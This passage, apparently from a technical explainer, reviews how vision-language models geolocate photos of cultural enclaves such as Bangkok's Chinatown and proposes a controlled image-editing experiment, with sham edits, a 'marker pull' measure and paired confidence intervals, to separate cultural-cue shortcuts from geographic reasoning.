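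For example, suppose Thai script alone gives an answer quality of 0.8, a Bangkok taxi alone gives 0.6, having both gives 1, and having neither gives 0. The script adds 0.8 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its weight is the average, 0.6. The taxi adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its weight is 0.4. If the model's reasoning includes the script but not the taxi, its "thinking score" is 0.6.

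These weights depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers used to estimate v for every set of clues. They therefore reflect how useful Gemini rated each clue, not how much the clue influenced the model under test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the tested models, and without web search it had the highest thinking score on both video sites and for both types of answer. Its reasoning may have been the best, but a model used as a judge could also favour reasoning like its own.

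The thinking score was only weakly correlated with the answer score. Across models and settings, the correlation ranged from 0.118 to 0.389, so the thinking score accounted for about 1% to 15% of the variation in answer scores. Qian and colleagues treat a higher correlation as a sign of more faithful reasoning. But a clear photo of a well-known street could raise both scores even if the model answered from memory and listed the clues afterwards.

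A model's thinking score depends on how much of its reasoning appears in its output. On the YouTube puzzles that required a place name, with web search, GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort had an answer score of 83.1% and a thinking score of 0.223. Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same answer score, 84.7%, but a thinking score of 0.742. The researchers found that GPT-5's output contained only high-level summaries of its reasoning, so it may have used many clues that weren't in the text given to the judge. The absence of a clue from a model's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use it.

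### Recognising a clue and reasoning from it

A model may detect the right clue but fail to use it. In *Can Vision-Language Models be a Good Guesser?* (2024), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested detection and use separately. They collected 6,296 photos from 30 countries, taken between 1826 and 2021, choosing ones whose origin a person could work out from buildings, clothing, writing or other details.

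The recognition step tested image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers the rest of a model can use. A version of CLIP matched 68.3% of the photos to the right country. The reasoning step tested two models that combined this encoder with a language model. The better one, OpenFlamingo, named the right country for 48.9% of the photos, but for only 40.3% when it also had to give a reason.

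| Task | CLIP encoder | OpenFlamingo, short answer | OpenFlamingo, with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country (30 options) | 68.3% | 48.9% | 40.3% |
| World region (8 options) | 85.6% | 22.5% | 24.0% |

The encoder had evidently captured information that the full model did not use well. OpenFlamingo even did worse on regions than on countries, and in some cases the language models failed to connect a country with its region. Some of the written reasons did not match the photo, and some did not support the answer. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether the full models lost the information on its way to the language component or whether that component received it and reasoned badly.

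Both full models are far weaker than current ones, so the size of the gap is now mainly of historical interest. The distinction still matters for enclaves, because a model that places Bangkok's Chinatown in China may have missed the Thai script, or may have read it and given it too little weight.

### What maps and probes can show

Written explanations are unreliable, so researchers also look inside models. An attention map shows how strongly a model draws on each part of an image.

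Zhang and colleagues made related maps that matched the words for a place to patches of the photo. For a photo from China, CLIP's map highlighted the Chinese characters on a board, and for one from Malaysia it highlighted a banner with the word "Malaysian". The maps show that CLIP associated the writing with the place, but not how many patches mattered, because the researchers always displayed the top quarter.

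If an attention map for a photo of Bangkok's Chinatown shows a bright patch over the Chinese characters, the model might have used them as evidence for China, used them to recognise a Chinatown, or read them but given more weight to the Thai script. Attention to a region doesn't determine the answer, because the model can process the region's content without relying on it. Saliency maps, such as those Zhou and colleagues made for HoloGeo, come closer to measuring influence, but many of them estimate the effect of tiny pixel changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a whole sign.

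A probe tests whether a model's internal values contain a particular kind of information. *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* trained a simple regression to predict latitude and longitude from the values at each layer. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the regression did no better than always guessing the average coordinates. When the prompt asked for coordinates, R² reached 0.88 for landmark photos in a Qwen model. Without a prompt, the location information faded in the later layers of Gemma, and R² sometimes fell below zero.

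Even a probe with an R² of 0.88 predicts location only coarsely. Its typical error is about 35% (the square root of 1 − 0.88) of the error from always guessing the average. If the longitudes in the collection had a standard deviation of 70 degrees, the probe's typical error would be about 24 degrees, nearly twice the difference in longitude between Bangkok and Guangzhou. The probe could often identify the right part of the world but would struggle to detect an origin-country error in Bangkok.

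A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. The regression learns from the true coordinates, so it can find patterns in a layer's activations that the model doesn't use when it answers. It may also learn its own shortcut. If most of its training photos with Chinese characters come from China, it could place Bangkok's Chinatown in China even when the model correctly answers Thailand.

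To show that a model uses the location information it encodes, researchers would have to change the internal values that encode it and see whether the answer changes. They can do this only with open models, which excludes GPT-5 and Gemini.

### Using an explanation to choose edits

Researchers can test any model by editing the photo, and the model's explanation can help them decide what to change. If a model cites a Thai number plate as evidence for Bangkok, they can remove the plate and ask again. They should also try removing, in a separate copy of the photo, an equally large detail that the model did not cite. If the answer changes only when the plate is removed, the result supports the model's explanation.

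If removing the plate doesn't change the answer, the plate may still have contributed, as the Tiffany shopfront in Columbus may have. Researchers can then keep removing whatever the model cites next until the answer changes. If the model still answers "Bangkok" when nothing visible points to Thailand, memory or a default answer becomes the more likely explanation.

If a model answers "China" for a photo of an enclave, researchers should test whether the lanterns influenced the answer, even if the explanation never mentions them. In the tests with dishes, the answers changed after researchers added a flag, which showed the flag's influence whether or not the model mentioned it.

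## An experiment that would separate cultural shortcuts from geographic reasoning

Editing one photo can show whether one model used one cue. To choose between the three explanations, researchers would need to make the same edits to photos of many streets, both famous and obscure, and count how often the model's answer changes to the enclave's country of origin. Nobody appears to have done this for enclaves, but published studies already contain most of the components, which the proposed experiment would combine.

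### Four groups of streets

The experiment would start with new photographs of four kinds of street. With Bangkok's Chinatown as the enclave, they could be as follows.

| Group | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave streets | A street in Bangkok's Chinatown | The markers and the location disagree |
| Ordinary streets in the host city | A shopping street elsewhere in Bangkok | A baseline, and a place to insert markers |
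| Origin-country streets with markers | A street with lanterns in Guangzhou | Checks that the model still answers "China" when it should |
| Origin-country streets without markers | A Guangzhou street with no lanterns or readable Chinese text | Checks whether the model can recognise China from other evidence |

Each ordinary street should match its enclave street in width, traffic, type of shop and amount of readable Thai text. Photographers should take the photos in all four groups with the same camera, at the same height and time of day. If the Thai photos came from Google and the Chinese ones from Baidu, a model could tell the countries apart by the camera.

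The streets in China help show whether a model has become better at telling them from enclave streets or just answers "China" less often. Suppose a model places 20% of enclave streets and 95% of marked Chinese streets in China, and these figures fall to 5% and 70% after a warning about cultural markers. The model makes fewer origin-country errors, but the gap between the two groups has shrunk from 75 points to 65, so it has not become better at telling them apart.

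*Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) found this pattern in medical imaging, where a model can avoid reporting lesions that aren't there by reporting fewer lesions overall. Gurram tried twelve ways of training or combining models and 270 rules for turning their outputs into decisions. Every apparent gain came from a change in how readily the model reported a lesion, and none came from the model getting better at distinguishing images with a lesion from those without.

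The enclaves should include several cultures, partly because models already name China too often. If a model answered "Ethiopia" for Little Ethiopia in Los Angeles, the error would be easier to interpret, since models don't usually default to Ethiopia.

Researchers should also include little-known enclaves. In Sydney, they could pair Haymarket, the tourist Chinatown, with Hurstville, a suburb with many Chinese shops and few tourists. Before testing any model, they could estimate how famous each street is by counting the public photos taken within 100 metres of it.

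The photographs should be unpublished and more recent than the models' training data, as some of those in Huang and colleagues' checks were. Researchers should practise their edits and prompts on photos from districts that they leave out of the final test. Lee and colleagues recommend a similar separation by coordinates.

### Removing, replacing and inserting markers

An image editor would make several versions of each photo, each from the original. In photos of enclave streets, it would remove the Chinese markers in one version and replace them with Thai ones in another. In photos of ordinary streets, it would add Chinese markers. Every photo would also get a sham edit, which redraws the same area without changing what it shows.

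Removing the signs from a shopping street makes it look oddly bare, and their absence may itself be evidence about the place. Replacing them keeps the street looking busy but adds evidence for Thailand. If both edits reduce the number of "China" answers by about the same amount, neither side effect is likely to explain the result.

The sham edit is necessary because the editing process itself can change a model's answer. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B judged whether a statement about each of 500 photos was true, false or undecided. Researchers ran every photo through an editor twice, once to remove an object and once with an instruction to preserve everything.

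| When the model answered | Answers changed by removing an object | Answers changed by the sham edit |
|---|---|---|
| Before explaining | 9.4% | 3.6% |
| After explaining | 13.8% | 8.0% |

Without the sham edit, the researchers might have credited all of the changes in the middle column to the missing object.

A sham edit can be a weak control if the editor barely changes the picture, so it should redraw an area of the same size and shape as the real edit. Gurram also controlled for location by erasing a lesion in one version of an image and, in another, having the editor redraw a ring of equal area just outside the lesion while leaving the lesion intact. The equivalent in a Chinatown photo would be to redraw the wall around a lantern and leave the lantern unchanged.

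Inserting markers also requires a control, because adding any object changes the scene. A plain awning or banner of the same size would be enough, similar to the apples and teddy bears Kim and colleagues used in their food test. The markers should hang where a shopkeeper would hang them, unlike the flags in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, which were pasted into the corner of the photos.

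### Script, decoration and architecture

A Chinatown usually has Chinese writing, lanterns and distinctive buildings, so a test that adds all three together can't show which one affects the model's guess. The experiment can instead show an ordinary street in eight versions, one for each combination of the three markers, including none. Testing combinations is necessary because lanterns might have no effect alone but a large effect beside Chinese writing.

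Putting every type into the same streets also makes the types easier to compare than in Zhou and colleagues' results, where each type came from a different set of photos.

The inserted writing should be ordinary words such as "pharmacy" or "noodles", because a place name would repeat the test of false signs. Mainland China mostly uses simplified characters, while Hong Kong, Taiwan and many older Chinatowns use traditional ones. A model would therefore be right to treat traditional characters as weak evidence for the mainland. Researchers should test both forms and decide beforehand whether "Hong Kong" or "Taiwan" counts as an origin-country answer.

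The experiment should also use many different signs and lanterns, because a result based on one repeated sign might apply only to that sign. When Li and colleagues tried using a Qwen model to write false signs for *SIGNPOST-BENCH*, 84.5% of its suggestions were identical across photos, so they chose Gemini instead.

Architecture is the hardest type of marker to edit, since a gate or a tiled roof covers much of the picture. Instead of editing, a photographer could stand at the edge of an enclave and take one photo facing the gate and another facing away, although the rest of the view would also change. Decorations allow a closer comparison. Many streets have lanterns only around the Lunar New Year, so a photographer could take the same view with and without them, a few weeks apart. If the edited and unedited comparisons gave similar results, there would be less reason to attribute those results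 to the editing.

### Asking about place and culture separately

Each model would be asked where each photo was taken and, in a separate conversation, which culture or cultures the signs, decorations and buildings display. The conversations are separate because a model that has just written "Chinese" may become more or less likely to write "China".

Li and colleagues combined similar questions in one prompt, asking two models to name the region that the scene suggested, the region that the text suggested, and a final region. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the false text in 37.7% of cases and GPT-4o mini in 56.8%. When the same models gave only coordinates, 10.0% and 16.7% of their answers fell within 50 km of the false place. Much of the difference is probably because a whole region is easier to hit than a 50 km circle, but the wording of the prompt may have contributed.

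The culture question shows whether a model that placed the street correctly had detected the Chinese markers. If the model answers "Thai", it may have had no conflict to resolve.

The main prompt should ask for the location in a plain question, as an ordinary user might. Researchers could repeat part of the test with Huang and colleagues' eleven-point prompt to find out whether it reduces the errors.

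A single answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving a different one. With open models, researchers can calculate the probability of each country on a fixed list, as *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* did for its answer options. Those probabilities cover only the listed options, so they may not match what the model would write without the list. With other models, researchers would have to ask the same question many times and count how often the model names each country.

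Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. In that example, asking each question four times halves the variance of the average score. Asking ten times reduces it by 60%, and more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds. Ten answers per picture would therefore be enough, and any remaining budget would be better spent on more streets.

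Miller also advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. Li and colleagues set it to zero, which hides any shift too small to change the most likely answer.

### What each view predicts

The table gives the predictions for streets in Thailand. "Known" streets are ones the model has probably seen often in training, and "local evidence" means anything that points to Thailand.

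| Condition | Whole scene | One salient cue | Defaults and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous enclave, unedited | Thailand, usually Bangkok | China if the Chinese markers are the most conspicuous cue, otherwise Thailand | Bangkok |
| Little-known enclave with equally strong local evidence | Thailand about as often as in the famous enclave | Same as in the famous enclave | Fewer correct cities, with many answers naming Bangkok |
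| Markers removed from an enclave | Thailand, slightly more often | Fewer "China" answers, with the next cue deciding | No change on known streets |
| Markers replaced with Thai ones | Thailand, more often | Thailand nearly always | No change on known streets |
| Markers inserted, strong local evidence | Almost no move to China | A large move to China | No change on known streets, and a move to Thailand's best-known Chinatown on others |
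| Markers inserted, weak local evidence | A clear move to China | A large move to China | A move to a famous city, possibly in China |
| Inserted markers made larger | Little change | A larger move to China | Little change |
| Sham edit | No change | No change | No change |
| Chinese street with markers | China | China | China, often a famous city |
| Chinese street without markers | China if enough other evidence remains | Whatever the next cue suggests | China on known streets, a default elsewhere |

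The original Chinatown test had only one condition, an unedited famous enclave. This condition does little to separate the whole-scene view from memory, since under both the model should answer "Bangkok". Adding cultural markers to a street with weak local evidence doesn't help much either, because the model could answer "China" under all three views.

The predictions of the whole-scene view and the salient-cue view differ most when the inserted markers conflict with strong local evidence. Enlarging the markers is a second test. A larger lantern is no better evidence of China than a smaller one if both are easy to recognise, so more "China" answers with the larger lantern would suggest that salience influences the model's guesses. The reverse test would enlarge a Thai sign in an enclave and check whether the "China" answers disappear.

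Reliance on memorised places and default answers is easiest to detect away from famous streets. For example, researchers could insert Chinese markers into street images from a smaller city such as Chiang Mai. A model that reads the street correctly should still answer "Chiang Mai", or at least "Thailand". If its answer changes to Bangkok, it has probably recognised a Chinatown in Thailand and named the best-known one. Scoring only by country would miss this error, so researchers should also record the city.

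A model could match different columns in different places, for example by relying on memorization in Bangkok's Chinatown but on lanterns in Hurstville. Averaging over the streets would hide this, so the results for known and unknown streets should stay separate.

### Measuring marker pull

The main measurement would be marker pull, the change in origin-country answers that the markers cause beyond the effect of editing:

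marker pull = share of origin-country answers after insertion − share after the sham edit

For removal, the measure is the share after the sham edit minus the share after the marker is removed. Gurram built a similar measure for medical images. It is the rate at which a model does not report a lesion after the lesion is removed, minus the rate after a control edit. A perfect model would score 1, and a model that gave the same answer to every image would score 0. Nine leading models from 2026 scored between 0.269 and 0.470.

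Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers test one model on 200 ordinary streets and count one answer for each version.

| | Marked version placed in China | Marked version placed elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham version placed in China | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Sham version placed elsewhere | 21 | 175 | 196 |
| Total | 24 | 176 | 200 |

The model places 12% of the marked versions and 2% of the sham versions in China, so the marker pull is 10 points. Without the sham versions, the pull would appear to be 12 points, because it would include the four streets that the model places in China even without markers.

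Because both versions show the same street, the right calculation uses the change on each street. The change is +1 for the 21 streets that switch to China, −1 for the one that switches away and 0 for the other 178. Miller gives the standard error for paired results as

standard error = √(variance of the changes ÷ number of streets)

The variance here is about 0.1005, so the standard error is √(0.1005 ÷ 200), or about 2.24 points. The 95% interval is 10 ± 1.96 × 2.24, or about 5.6 to 14.4 points. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give a slightly wider interval, from about 5.1 to 14.9.

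If the model gives ten answers to each picture, the change on a street is the share of answers naming China for the marked picture minus the share for the sham picture. If those shares are 70% and 10%, the change is 0.6. The sample size is still the number of streets, 200, not the 2,000 answers.

Streets in the same district aren't fully independent either. Suppose the 200 streets come from 20 districts, with ten in each. Two districts have eight switches to China each, five have one each, and one has the single switch away. Nothing changes in the other 12. The pull is still 10 points, but most of it comes from two districts. Miller's formula for grouped data adds up the deviations from the average within each district before squaring them:

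standard error = (1 ÷ n) × √[Σ over districts (Σ over streets (change − average change))²]

where n is the number of streets. In this example, the standard error rises to about 5.3 points, and the interval runs from −0.5 to 20.5. The same 21 switches no longer rule out a pull of zero. This isn't an extreme case, since Miller found that grouping roughly tripled the standard error on one widely used reading test. For the same number of photos, researchers would do better to visit more districts than to photograph more streets in each.

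With several models, cultures and types of marker, some comparisons will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample whole groups of related items and correct for the number of comparisons. The correction covers every comparison it runs, so researchers can't report only the favourable ones. Researchers should also name one main comparison before they collect any answers, such as the pull on unfamiliar streets with strong local evidence.

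*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which draws on earlier work measuring small changes in a model's output, provides further checks, including a null test and a positive control. For the null test, where the true effect is zero, researchers could collect two batches of answers to the same sham pictures and confirm that the measured difference between them is close to zero. The positive control is a change that should have an effect, such as adding a large sign reading "Guangzhou railway station".

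A result that isn't significant may mean only that the test was too small to detect a pull, so researchers should decide in advance how large a pull would matter. Suppose they choose three percentage points. If two of the 200 streets switch to China and two switch away, the confidence interval runs from about −2 to 2 points, ignoring any grouping by district. The whole interval is within the limit, so they can conclude that any pull is negligible by their standard.

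### Separating over-reliance from reasonable updating

A marker pull above zero is not necessarily a fault, for the same reason that a positive Bias Harmfulness isn't. But the pull should shrink as the opposing evidence grows.

Researchers could vary the evidence for Thailand on a single street by covering the Thai script, then the number plates, then the taxis, with a matching sham edit for each version. Suppose the inserted markers multiply the odds that the street is in China rather than Thailand by 40, and are independent of the other evidence within each country.

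| Odds before the markers | Odds with the markers | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 1 for Thailand | 8 to 1 for China | China |
| 100 to 1 for Thailand | 2.5 to 1 for Thailand | Thailand |
| 2,000 to 1 for Thailand | 50 to 1 for Thailand | Thailand |

A model that weighs the evidence well should switch its answer to China on the streets in the first row and rarely on those in the last. If the markers shift its answers toward China by a similar amount in every row, that would be good evidence that it relies on them too much. A model that answers "Thailand" throughout would be giving the markers too little weight in the first row, even though it would look robust.

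Researchers would have to estimate the factor of 40 by counting markers in representative photos from both countries, and it would vary with the photo collection. The model's own probabilities allow a check that depends less on knowing the strength of each local clue. If an open model gives Thailand a probability of 99.9% and China 0.1% on the sham version, its odds are 999 to 1 for Thailand. Markers worth a factor of 40 should reduce those odds to about 25 to 1, still in favor of Thailand. An answer of "China" would mean that the model gave the markers far more weight than that, or that its original confidence was not a reliable measure of its evidence.

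Models can also be compared with people, but only with people who know the places. Huang and colleagues showed 100 of their street views to university students in sets of ten, with three students per set. The students named the right continent for 33.7% of the images, the right country for 9.5% and the right city for 1.7%, and most reported that they were just guessing. GPT-4o named the right city for 63.3% of the same images. Someone who can't recognise Thai script can't use it as evidence against the lanterns, so a high marker pull among such students would not make the same result acceptable in a model.

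Residents of the host and origin countries and expert GeoGuessr players, such as those who took part in *GeoRC*, would be better judges. Each person should see only one version of a street, because anyone who had seen the original would notice the new lanterns. The same formula would then give a marker pull for people. Suppose the model's marker pull were 10 points. If the human marker pull on the same pictures were 8 points, most of the model's pull would be in line with informed human judgement. If it were 1 point, the model would be relying on the markers far more than well-informed people do.

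### Checking the edits and hiding addresses

Automatic checks can reject the worst edits. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes a check that requires enough change inside the intended area and very little outside it. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, researchers rejected pictures if more than 20% of the pixels had changed or if less than half of the changed area belonged to the object.

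Those filters, together with a check that the photo contained a removable object, kept only 35.5% of the candidates in one collection and 41.1% in the other. If a similar filter kept mostly simple streets with plain walls, the results might not apply to crowded ones, so researchers should report what they removed. If any version of a street is removed, they should also remove the others so that the marked and sham averages cover the same places.

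People would then check the remaining pictures without knowing which ones had been edited. They should say whether each picture looks edited and, separately, whether it still shows the culture in question. Gurram's study shows why both questions are needed. Two trainee doctors were barely better than chance at telling edited medical images from unedited ones, yet they still reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings where a lesion had been erased. The edits looked natural but may not have removed all the evidence. In a picture of a Chinatown, an editor might similarly remove the lanterns and signs but miss a dragon on a lamp post.

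A street plate reading "Yaowarat Road", the main street of Bangkok's Chinatown, lets a model name the city from a single line of text. Using the plate is legitimate, but it makes the three views hard to tell apart. In one version of each enclave street, researchers should therefore hide telephone numbers and the kinds of text that Li and colleagues class as place-specific: street names, addresses, postcodes, district names and businesses that exist in only one place. General Thai words should stay, because they are part of the scene evidence that the model is supposed to weigh against the Chinese markers.

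If the model still answers "Bangkok" with this text hidden, it relied on other evidence, a memorized street or a default answer. If it changes to "China", its original answer depended on the text. Comparing results for the famous and little-known enclaves would help distinguish memorization from the use of other evidence.

### What the experiment could not settle

Even a flawless edit can produce an implausible street. Few real streets have Chinese gates, lanterns and shop signs but no other trace of a Chinese community, and a model may never have learned to handle such a scene. The marker pull could therefore be larger or smaller than in a real enclave. The photographs taken before and after the Lunar New Year avoid this problem, but only for decorations. Repeating the edits with a second image editor would show whether the results depend on the particular editor used, though both editors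 could share the same faults.

The problem of unknown training data is harder to solve. A street with few public photos may still appear in a private collection, an old video or an estate agent's listing, which a count of public photos would miss. A high score in Hurstville would therefore make memory a less likely explanation, but wouldn't rule it out. Only a model's developers can search its full training data, unless they publish it. Researchers could run the experiment on models with published training data, but the results might not apply to the most capable commercial models.

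The experiment also measures a model's answers, not how it reached them. A model that weighs every cue and one that has learned a simple rule, such as "Chinese signs with Thai script mean Bangkok", would both pass most of the conditions. Testing uncommon pairs of cultures, such as Ethiopian shops in a Thai city, would make a ready-made rule less likely. But rarer pairs appear on fewer real streets, so the result would depend more on edited images.
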